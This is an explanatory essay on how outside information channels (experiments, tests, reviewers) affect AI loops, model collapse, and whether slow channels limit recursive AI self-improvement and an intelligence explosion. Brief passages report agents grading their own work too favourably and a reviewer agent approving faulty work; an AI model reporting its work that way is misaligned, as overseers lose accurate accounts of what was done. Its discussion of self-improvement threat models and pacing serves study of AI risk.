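# How fast outside information reaches AI loops, and whether slow sources hold them back

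## Outside information and how its speed is measured

An AI loop consists of one or more AI systems working in rounds, with the output of each round feeding into the next. Examples include a coding agent that keeps revising its own program and a series of language models in which each model learns from text its predecessor wrote. Nearly every useful loop also takes in information that it did not produce, such as the result of a laboratory experiment, a reviewer's verdict, the output of a program or a page from the web. These sources differ enormously in speed and accuracy, and people who study AI progress disagree about the effects of these differences. They mainly disagree about whether slow sources hold back escalation, meaning growth from round to round in what a loop can do, in its scale or in the consequences of its actions.

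### One loop and its channels

Codex, OpenAI's software agent, is a well-documented example. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes its smallest round. The agent sends a prompt to a language model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command on the computer. If the model requests a tool, the agent runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

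A larger loop surrounds the small one. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that spent five months building a software product without writing any code by hand. An engineer describes a task. Codex writes the change, tests and reviews it, requests reviews from other agents, responds to their comments and any from people, and revises until the agent reviewers have no more objections. The change then goes into the product, and the next task starts from the updated version.

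A channel is any source that brings a loop information it did not produce itself, and this loop has several. One is the computer that executes the program, because neither the model nor the engineers could be sure that the program would start, or how quickly, until the computer ran it. The others are users who report bugs, the web search that Bolin lists among the agent's tools, and human reviewers, although the team does not require human review.

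Tests are partly outside information, because the pass or fail result comes from outside the loop even when the standard is set inside it. In Lopopolo's project, Codex wrote both the program and its tests, so a passing test shows that the program does what the model expected, which may differ from what anybody wanted.

It is less clear whether agent reviewers count as a channel. A second copy of a model that reads the same code may catch slips, but it has no facts that the first copy lacked. In an Anthropic engineering post on long-running coding agents, agents that graded their own work tended to praise it even when a person could see that it was mediocre, so the developer gave the grading to a separate agent. At first that agent found real faults but approved the work anyway. It became a good reviewer after the developer gave it a browser tool for clicking through the running application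 and spent several rounds reading its logs, looking for judgements that differed from the developer's own and rewriting its instructions. Much of what this reviewer contributed therefore came from two channels, the running application and the developer's taste. The developer conveyed that taste slowly, but the agent then applied it at machine speed.

### Latency, bandwidth and fidelity

The loop period is the time from one round to the next. A channel's latency is the time between asking it a question and receiving the answer. Its bandwidth is the amount of new information it delivers per unit of time, however long each answer takes. Its fidelity is how closely its answers match the fact the loop is meant to learn.

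The "speed" of a source can mean either its latency or its bandwidth. Suppose a loop with a period of one hour is searching for chemical compounds that dissolve in water. A laboratory accepts a tray of 1,000 compounds at the start of each month and returns all the results thirty days later, so it has high bandwidth (1,000 results a month) but long latency (thirty days). A chemist who answers within a minute but takes only one question a day has short latency (one minute) but low bandwidth (thirty results a month).

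The laboratory is much better for the loop if all the questions can be written in advance. But if each question depends on the previous answer, the loop can complete about twelve steps a year with the laboratory and 365 with the chemist. Opening a second laboratory would double the bandwidth without increasing the number of dependent steps the loop could complete in a year.

Fidelity varies independently of both. The chemist answers from memory and may be wrong, whereas the laboratory takes a measurement. The kind of error matters as well as the amount. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many answers, but if the chemist always overrates one family of compounds, asking more questions reinforces the mistake. In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) draw the same distinction for training signals: independent errors average out over many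 updates, while systematic bias accumulates.

### Why a loop needs outside information

The theoretical reason is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. It uses a quantity called mutual information, written I(X;Y), which measures how much a person who learns Y thereby learns about X. Let X be some facts about the world, Y the data that a system holds about them, and Z anything the system computes from Y without further access to X. Then

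I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing alone cannot add information about the world. Software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a number plate, but if two different plates would have left exactly the same blur, sharpening cannot reveal which car went past. Randomness does not help either, because it gives a system more guesses but no way to tell which one is right.

Li and colleagues apply the theorem to models that learn from their own output. If a model generates text and its successor trains on that text alone, the successor can contain at most as much information about the world as the first model did, because everything it learns has passed through that model. They call such a loop closed. A loop is open when an outside signal, such as a test result, a proof checker or a fixed set of grading rules, influences which outputs are kept. In one round, an open loop can gain at most the information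 about the world that the signal adds to what the model already holds. It makes sense to measure bandwidth the same way, because one surprising laboratory result may add more information than a thousand that the model could have predicted.

The signal also has to stay fixed while the model changes. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's separate reviewing agent as support, since it did not adapt to the agent whose work it graded. Anthropic's results are weaker evidence than they suggest. A single agent produced a game-making program whose games ignored the player's input, and a setup with a reviewer produced one that worked. But that setup also included a planning agent and cost more than twenty times as much, so the reviewer's share of the improvement is unknown.

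The theorem settles less than it may seem to. It sets a ceiling on what a loop can know, but a learner with limited computing power may be far below that ceiling and still gain from computation, as Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. The theorem also does not require people to be involved. Zenil and colleagues distinguish autonomy from isolation, since a system that reads instruments, runs experiments and submits its conjectures to independent checkers might need very little human labour and still be open to correction. They think the important thing is whether the system keeps channels through which outside evidence can prove it wrong. They add that this is more pressing when proposals are easy to generate, because the hard part is then deciding which of them to keep.

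In practice, closed loops lose information, although the inequality would allow them to keep all of it. The best-studied form of this loss is model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a degenerative process in which models learn from data that earlier models generated and gradually lose the original distribution. Rare cases disappear first, and later the output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data. The main cause is sampling. Suppose a fact appears in one text in a thousand, and each new model learns from a thousand texts written by the last one. The chance that none of them contains the fact is about 37%, and once the fact is lost, nothing inside the loop can restore it. Limits on what a model can represent and imperfections in how it learns add further errors.

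Researchers disagree about how much this threatens real systems. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, report that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. But much depends on whether developers keep the old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. Error rose from one model to the next when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the original stories. Their image models still got worse when their output was added to the old data, though much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight different definitions of collapse in 28 papers. They argue that the most alarming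 predictions assume developers delete all their old data after every round, which developers do not do. They still consider the loss of rare cases a real danger, which seems the right lesson to take from the debate.

Le (2026) observes in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* that the remedies that work all bring in something from outside the loop, whether fresh human text, retained human text, checks on correctness or human curation. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) builds this into a training procedure. A model learns from its own loop until the measured gain stays below a threshold for two consecutive rounds, then switches to outside samples, because further closed training would make it contract. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a comparison with human thinking, that reliable learning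 of this kind needs at least one stage of the loop anchored outside the model.

### Waiting and degrading

A slow channel could hold a loop back either by making it wait for an answer or by leaving it to continue without one and perform worse. Nothing described so far shows that either happens.

A channel is blocking if the loop needs its answer before it can continue. The loop period then cannot be shorter than the channel's latency. If the laboratory in the example is a blocking channel, an hourly loop becomes a monthly one, and doubling the speed of the model would save half an hour a month.

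If the channel is non-blocking, the loop keeps its hourly period and completes about 720 rounds before the laboratory reports. The delay then lowers the quality of the work, by an amount that depends on how quickly uncorrected errors build up. Li and colleagues give a small example from their unfinished research. They had a model infer a user's requirements and judge whether answers met them, and they repeatedly trained it on its own past judgements. Each time, the model accepted fewer of the same answers, until it rejected nearly all of them. Its criticisms looked plausible at every step. They publish no figures, so the example shows that such drift can happen but little about how fast.

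Le's work suggests that uncorrected loops go wrong in two ways. Each copy of a piece of knowledge is slightly worse than the last even if the world stays the same, and when the world changes, even a perfect copy goes out of date. Le tested the second problem by training a small language model over many generations on 2,000 invented facts that changed at a set rate. The faster the facts changed, the less accurate the model became and the more outdated answers it gave. Models that inherited their predecessors' weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) did better when the facts stayed the same, but retained more outdated facts when they changed. This implies that a slow channel can repair bad copying if it has enough bandwidth to deliver a large archive of old results, but that only recent results can repair staleness, which requires low latency.

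Degradation slows escalation only where the loss of accuracy makes the loop less able to continue. For example, a judge that rejects everything halts any process that depends on it. But a loop can also become less accurate while its scale and the consequences of its actions keep growing, in which case the degradation does harm without slowing escalation.

Waiting and degrading are two possible limits on a loop, and they require different evidence. Showing that waiting limits a loop requires the latencies of its channels and some reason to think that the loop cannot ask its questions in parallel or replace the slow channel with a faster one. Showing that degrading limits a loop requires tracking the quality of its work through many uncorrected rounds to see whether its growth falters. Knowing that an experiment takes a month doesn't help answer this second question, just as experiments on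 model collapse don't help answer the first.

Lopopolo's team ran into two demands on human time, one after the other. As Codex produced more code, people could not check it fast enough. The team gave Codex direct access to the application's screens, logs and performance measurements, passed almost all reviewing to other agents, and kept few checks that could block a change, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Then the code began to drift, because Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the product, including poor ones. For a while the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up. That did not scale, so they wrote their preferences down as rules that background agents now enforce. This is a single project, described by the company that makes the agent, and Lopopolo says that nobody yet knows how well such a product holds together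 over years.

### Three views

One view is that slow channels set the pace, because some of the facts a loop needs can reach it only through them. A second is that fast channels are enough, because executed code, simulators and searches supply so much information that a loop seldom has to wait for slower sources. A third is that loops drift toward fast but less accurate sources, because the people who run them and the training process both favour the signals that arrive soonest and cost least.

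These views disagree on questions that evidence can address. How long does each channel take, and how much of the delay could money or better organisation remove? If most of the laboratory's month is spent queueing, the first view is much weaker. How much does a loop lose when a proxy, meaning a fast or cheap channel, replaces a slower and more accurate one? If it loses very little, the habit that the third view describes is harmless, and the second view is close to right. Can an accurate answer still correct the loop if it arrives hundreds of rounds late, or for only a few cases in a thousand?

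## The view that slow channels set the pace

People who hold this view think that every loop eventually needs facts that can be gathered only as fast as events in the world allow, and that beyond this point a faster or smarter AI gains very little. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known version in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists have a version that concerns the number of experiments more than the time each one takes, and some AI researchers make a related argument about data.

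### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks that even then, extra intelligence is worth little once something else is in short supply, just as hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes.

The first limit on his list is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and hardware, people and even existing software take time to respond. Many experiments also have to run in sequence because each builds on the last one's results. A large project such as developing a cure for cancer may therefore have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot shorten. If the experiments are a blocking channel, that minimum is at least their latency multiplied by the number of dependent steps.

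The next limit is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. This is an example of the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add information about its source.

The essay is mainly about science outside AI research, which limits what it can show about AI loops. Amodei says in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but less than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit the effect. He doesn't work out what those factors would be in AI research, where a typical experiment is a program running on chips and doesn't depend on slow processes like cell growth.

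He also expects AI to find ways around many of the limits over time. It might, for example, invent laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals, or help redesign clinical trials. Although he is the best-known advocate of the view that slow channels set the pace, he thinks AI could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more, partly because many of those discoveries are independent and can be made in parallel.

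Two years later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, "driven primarily by AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". He added that this process was not yet fully autonomous, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Amodei heads an AI laboratory, so his account is not an independent measurement. It doesn't contradict the 2024 essay, which predicted that the limits would take effect eventually. But an effect he had expected to be smaller than people imagined was now one of his two reasons for calling for a slowdown.

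### The waiting limit

Simple arithmetic shows how waiting could cap a loop's speed. Suppose a loop spends a fraction f of each cycle waiting for results and the remaining 1 − f thinking, meaning everything the AI does for itself, such as planning, coding and analysis. If the AI learns to think s times faster, the thinking takes (1 − f)/s of the original cycle and the waiting still takes f. Dividing the old length of the cycle by the new one gives

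speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

As s grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 1/f but never exceeds it. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors when part of it has to run in sequence.

In a ten-day cycle with six days of thought and four of waiting, f is 0.4. An AI that thinks ten times faster finishes the cycle in 4.6 days, a speed-up of 2.17. At 100 times faster the cycle takes 4.06 days, a speed-up of 2.46, close to the ceiling of 2.5. The loop then spends over 98% of its time waiting. Any further increase in thinking speed would raise the pace by less than 2%, while cutting the wait from four days to two would nearly double it.

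Most of the gain from faster thinking comes early. In the example, the first tenfold increase in thinking speed more than doubles the pace, and the next adds only 13%. An acceleration like the one Amodei reported in 2026 is therefore to be expected whether the loop has no ceiling or is still far below one. A delay that few people would notice today can also matter a lot later. If waiting takes up only 1% of a cycle now, it would rule out a speed-up of more than 100 times.

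The formula assumes that the number of cycles and the length of each wait stay the same, but an AI might change both. Amodei notes that AI could design better experiments and learn more from the first round. If that halved the number of rounds in the example, the project would go almost five times faster, well past the supposed ceiling. An AI could also prepare for every likely result and run all the follow-up experiments at once, using more bandwidth to make up for long latency. Amodei's tenfold acceleration in biology needs such savings unless waiting takes up less than a tenth of research time today.

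The limit also applies only to growth that depends on new results, so a loop's scale and the consequences of its actions can keep growing even if its knowledge does not increase.

### Labour and experiments as complements

Economists ask how much progress a given quantity of research labour and a given quantity of experiments produce together. A standard tool for this is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function, or CES for short. Let L be research labour, whether human or artificial, and E the number of experiments, with both equal to 1 today. Let α be the weight on labour, between 0 and 1. The rate of progress Y is then

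Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the two inputs are perfect substitutes, so enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. When ρ is negative they are complements, like the pilots and planes in Amodei's air force.

A negative ρ puts a cap on what labour can achieve. Raising L to a negative power is the same as dividing 1 by a positive power of L, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. What remains is

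Y = (1 − α)^(1/ρ) × E

This limit is a fixed multiple of the number of experiments, and extra labour cannot raise it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, gives the example of ρ = −0.2, where he puts the maximum speed-up at about 30. With equal weights the formula gives 0.5^(−5), or 32, so his figure is about right.

The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. The figures below assume equal weights and no increase in experiments.

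| ρ | Speed-up from 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | none |

Whether a lack of experiments holds back a loop therefore depends on the value of ρ, not just on labour and experiments being complements. At ρ = −1, the cap would rule out explosive acceleration without more experiments, but at ρ = −0.1 it might be too high ever to matter. A loop would also approach the higher caps slowly. At ρ = −0.2, a million times today's labour gives only a 24-fold speed-up. Researchers disagree about the value of ρ in AI research and about whether the formula suits AI research at all.

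The waiting limit is the special case of CES with ρ = −1, a weight of f on experiments, and thinking speed in place of labour. Higher values of ρ describe research in which thinking can replace some experiments.

However, the two arguments suggest different remedies. In the CES formula, doubling the number of experiments doubles the ceiling, so a laboratory with enough money can raise it by buying more chips. Extra chips ease the waiting limit mainly by making each experiment run faster.

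### The delay between generations

A loop in which AI helps build its successor has a further delay. An improvement can't speed up later research until it reaches a working model, which may involve training, testing and deployment. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this delay with a reproduction number, R, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. R measures how strongly an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

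When research is very fast, the effects of an improvement grow at a rate of ln(R)/τ, where R is the factor by which they multiply each cycle and τ is the delay before an improvement feeds back into research. A cycle can't be shorter than τ. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the effects can't double faster than every six months, however many researchers or chips a laboratory adds. To double them every three months, the laboratory would have to halve the delay or raise R to 4.

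Slow channels can also reduce R. One factor in R is the fraction of potential gains that survive the whole development process, and Burtsev notes that human review or a shortage of experiments may become a bottleneck as the volume of work grows. If that fraction fell from 80% to 40%, an R of 1.6 would become 0.8. The loop would then stop amplifying its own improvements, which is a much bigger change than a delay.

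Burtsev's model only partly supports this view, though. He assumed a half-year delay in his main simulations and marked two illustrative levels of capability, one for human-level general AI and one for superintelligence. The simulated system took 72 years to get from the first to the second without feedback, and less than half a year with the strongest feedback he tried. He chose these settings to show what the model can do and doesn't offer them as forecasts. But they show that how much a delay limits growth depends on the strength of the feedback, and that strong feedback can produce a sudden change despite a delay of several months.

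Anthropic has since decided to lengthen the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on improving future AI. Parekh reports in *AI* (2026) that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Burtsev assumes a delay of half a year. If the wait adds to that delay, 14 days would lower the maximum growth rate by about 7%, and 60 to 90 days would lower it by 25% to 33%.

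Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that only six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so the waits would total only twelve weeks. The two men's positions fit poorly with the view that slow channels set the pace, since neither Häggström nor Amodei expects the existing delays in AI research to slow it enough.

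### Knowledge that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks a shortage of data will slow AI research even if the AI thinks quickly and has plenty of chips. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) sets out his argument. AI research draws on many skills, including designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects, running huge computing clusters and manufacturing chips. People learn these skills from experience and have never written down much of what they know. Other knowledge an AI would need depends on studies that nobody has run. Reed thinks learning more efficiently from data won't solve this, because the data doesn't exist yet.

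To show what creating the data would take, Reed imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wearing a camera, narrating their work and answering the AI's questions. He suspects that the AI would need months of recordings just to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that people would then need more time to learn how to use such unfamiliar data. Such delays might add several years to a takeoff that was expected to take months. He expects entirely new approaches to AI to take especially long.

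This argument combines a bandwidth problem with a latency problem. Unrecorded expertise is mostly a bandwidth problem, and money can help, since a company can record thousands of workers at once. AI developers already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Studies that nobody has run are a latency problem. Recording more workers won't reveal any sooner whether a way of managing a company works over twenty years. Reed's case is therefore strongest for skills that people can judge only by results that take years to appear, and it is unclear how many AI research skills are like that.

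More spending may not quickly increase the flow of outside information either. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that expertise is the main bottleneck. For example, training a model to resist hidden malicious instructions requires skilled attackers to design the tasks, and the supply of such people is limited. He warned that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop".

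Sceptics also point out that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, mastered the game in four hours, while self-driving has taken decades because safety and practical constraints slow every round of learning. But this analogy fits robots better than AI research, because a failed training run wastes money and chip time without injuring anyone. A research loop can therefore make far more mistakes than a car can. Davidson also thinks AI will become much more efficient at learning, and observes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours.

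AI researcher Nathan Lambert described several similar limits on the pace of AI research in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025). He was replying to *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI research becomes up to 100 times faster within a few years. Lambert argued that research would speed up that much only if its main obstacles were writing code and using chips efficiently. In his experience, it depends more on looking through data, building intuition and making expensive bets on a hunch. AI systems instead improve narrow signals, such as benchmark scores, through quick trial and error.

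Lambert gives an example from Tülu 3, a project to train an open language model. The team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find that the team could not have reached by steadily improving one score. He adds that chips are too scarce for companies to hand billions of dollars' worth to automated researchers. He also expects training on real-world tasks to be as slow as robotics, partly because the world keeps changing and a model would need constant retraining just to stay as good.

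Lambert predicted that AI would make a lot of progress without obviously accelerating. If Amodei's account of 2026 is right, that prediction has been wrong so far. The limits on speed may still be real, since a loop can speed up a lot before it reaches them.

### Whether AI research sustains its own acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to calculate whether the feedback is strong enough to keep itself going. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute (the computing power that goes into training). In their main calculation, this requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

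- **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put both at roughly a tripling per year, which gives 1.
- **The effect of algorithms on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points.
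- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the index, and they have almost no direct evidence for it.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is roughly 1, the acceleration sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison of two Anthropic models that are 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the recent Claude Opus 4.8. There was no conclusive evidence that the earlier model sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining.

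The limit that waiting puts on speed would widen the gap. If engineers work four times as fast but 40% of each research cycle is waiting, the whole cycle runs only 1.8 times as fast, a gain of about 4% per point.

Other reasonable assumptions reverse the result. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points was worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. They also list a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the loop would already have passed. But research effort may now be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. The calculation shows what people need to measure, but it is weak evidence about whether the loop has passed the threshold.

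It also can't show that slow channels are why the feedback is weak. Experiments might take too long, or the models might not be good enough at research yet, and better models would fix only the second problem.

Theoretical work by Cunningham and colleagues supports the view more directly. AI will probably speed up some parts of AI development much more than others, and they show that this can produce a growth spurt which then stalls. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use the same amount of computing. If AI made one of them need almost no computing and left the other unchanged, the total would fall only by about half. They expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model. Acceleration could also be narrow, with AI improving rapidly at optimising algorithms and other easily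 checked tasks while its usefulness in the wider economy grows slowly. In that case slow channels would set the pace only in some fields.

Laboratories have published self-reported figures that point the other way. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Both figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. A third figure is more relevant to Lambert's point about intuition. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. Its 2025 models did better than the humans half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. If independent tests confirmed this, research judgement would look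 less like a lasting bottleneck.

### What would refute the view

To refute the view, a loop would have to speed up by more than its slow channels seem to permit. A smaller speedup isn't enough, since the waiting limit allows for a large early gain. A research team could test this by recording how much of each cycle it spends waiting and then tracking its speed as its AI improves. Suppose waiting took up 40% of the cycle, and the team later reached equally good results five times as fast even though each experiment still took as long as before. The AI would then have found ways to use fewer rounds or run them in parallel, and the waiting would not have been a firm limit.

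The best test of the CES version is to increase labour while holding experiments fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing or, more cheaply, asking managers how much progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both. But doubling is too small a change to distinguish well between values of ρ. With equal weights, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.40 if ρ is −0.2 and 1.41 if ρ is 0, even though only the first case has a ceiling. With 100 times the labour, the factors are 6 and 10, a gap that an experiment might detect. Only AI labour could plausibly grow that much while a laboratory's computing for experiments stayed the same.

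Reed's argument would fail if a model trained mainly on artificial data could learn from a few real examples how to do something experts have never written down, such as running a chip factory.

Faster progress on benchmarks could come from more experiments and larger training runs, even if AI contributed little to the research, because the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. To rule that out, a laboratory would have to show that progress kept accelerating while its computing power and human staff stayed constant.

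## The view that fast channels are enough

Some researchers think AI progress could keep accelerating even if AI companies never bought another chip. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson imagine that AI systems can do every task in AI research and that the amount of hardware then stays fixed. The AI would write better AI software, which would make it better at writing the next version. If each improvement arrived sooner than the last, the result would be what they call a software intelligence explosion.

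### A loop made of software

"Software" here covers everything in AI except the hardware, including neural network design, training methods, training data and the programs that surround a finished model. A loop that improves software still needs outside information, but running programs can supply it, so the loop doesn't have to wait for a laboratory or a factory. If AI does all the research, the loop doesn't have to wait for people either.

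Training is the main remaining delay. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the time to train a new leading model at about three months, compared with many months to bring a new chip design into production and years to build a chip factory. AI companies also have direct access to their own researchers' work, which makes that work easier to automate than the chipmaking skills in Reed's example.

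AI labour would be plentiful. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computing power used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that within a few years it could run many millions. The first systems to match human researchers might be so inefficient that ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand people, but Eth and Davidson expect efficiency to improve.

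Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half. Each later doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, and progress becomes infinite after eight months. In reality, it would slow down as software approached physical limits. But if the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the second lasts three months and the third lasts four and a half, so the loop slows down from the start.

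Progress therefore accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. Eth and Davidson write r for the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. Software can still improve a lot when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in under a year.

The best data on r come from image recognition, where Epoch AI estimated it at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson guess that r for AI software as a whole is between 0.5 and 2, so either outcome is possible.

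### Forethought's estimates

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress means the recent annual gain from hardware and software together. They used their judgement to choose ranges for four quantities, then ran a model many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. They say they don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

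| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of pace from doubling parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The 60% figure seems to depend mostly on the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress equal six years of software progress. A sixfold speed-up lasting a year would be enough, without any further acceleration. Their chosen distribution gives about a 60% chance that the initial speed-up is at least sixfold. The ten-year figure depends more on the feedback, because it also requires software to be far from its limits and r to stay high for a long time.

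Nobody has observed a speed-up like this. Davidson and Houlden suppose that full automation replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In one survey they used, five researchers guessed that this would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times faster. A simple economic formula gave a 15-fold speed-up for software. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of eight, partly because weaker AI systems may have found the easiest improvements before full automation.

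Their value for r is also fragile. They start from the value of 1.4 for image recognition, raise it to 4 for gains in capability and improvements made after the main training run, and then lower it to 1.2, mainly because hardware is fixed and returns worsen over time. Without the increase for improvements after training, the same steps would give about 0.8, and progress would slow.

Another of the increases comes from treating a more capable AI as equivalent to more copies of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models capability and efficiency separately. Only efficiency gains let a laboratory run more automated researchers on the same chips. If AI becomes more capable but no more efficient, the number of automated researchers stays fixed and growth eventually slows.

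Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses the work to understand it, check its safety or assess legal risks. Their model contains no human review, so their estimates can't rule out that review would slow the loop. Their formula also sets ρ to zero, so a shortage of experiments never caps progress. But holding hardware constant makes their estimates more cautious, since companies would probably keep buying chips.

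### Getting more from each experiment

A large speed-up on fixed hardware requires AI to learn more from each experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares list ways to do this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that even very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results, but expect such thinkers to notice the delays and find ways to reduce them.

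Their example is the Human Genome Project, which its planners expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. This shows how much people can increase a channel's bandwidth when they work on it. It is weaker evidence about latency, because researchers can read many stretches of DNA at once and the project still took 13 years.

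When experiments depend on each other, choosing better ones can reduce how many are needed. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured the effect of better choices on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. A model or a human expert proposed each experiment, and a separate coding agent carried it out on a single chip, with 40 hours of chip time per attempt. A model that matched the best human expert's score in half the chip time received a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, received 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Because the experiments ran one at a time, better choices can reduce the time spent waiting for results.

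The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models' speed at matching a given result is improving much faster than their ability to surpass it.

The tasks also suit a fast loop, since scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and contains little random error. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the human experts used for comparison had been able to see their scores. Still, the result suggests that much of the advantage depends on a fast, accurate channel.

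Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a major component that was new to the research literature. This fits a hypothesis in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that systems trained mainly on human work may stay within existing human concepts. But none of the human experts' submissions contained such a component either, so the tasks may reward careful tuning more than invention.

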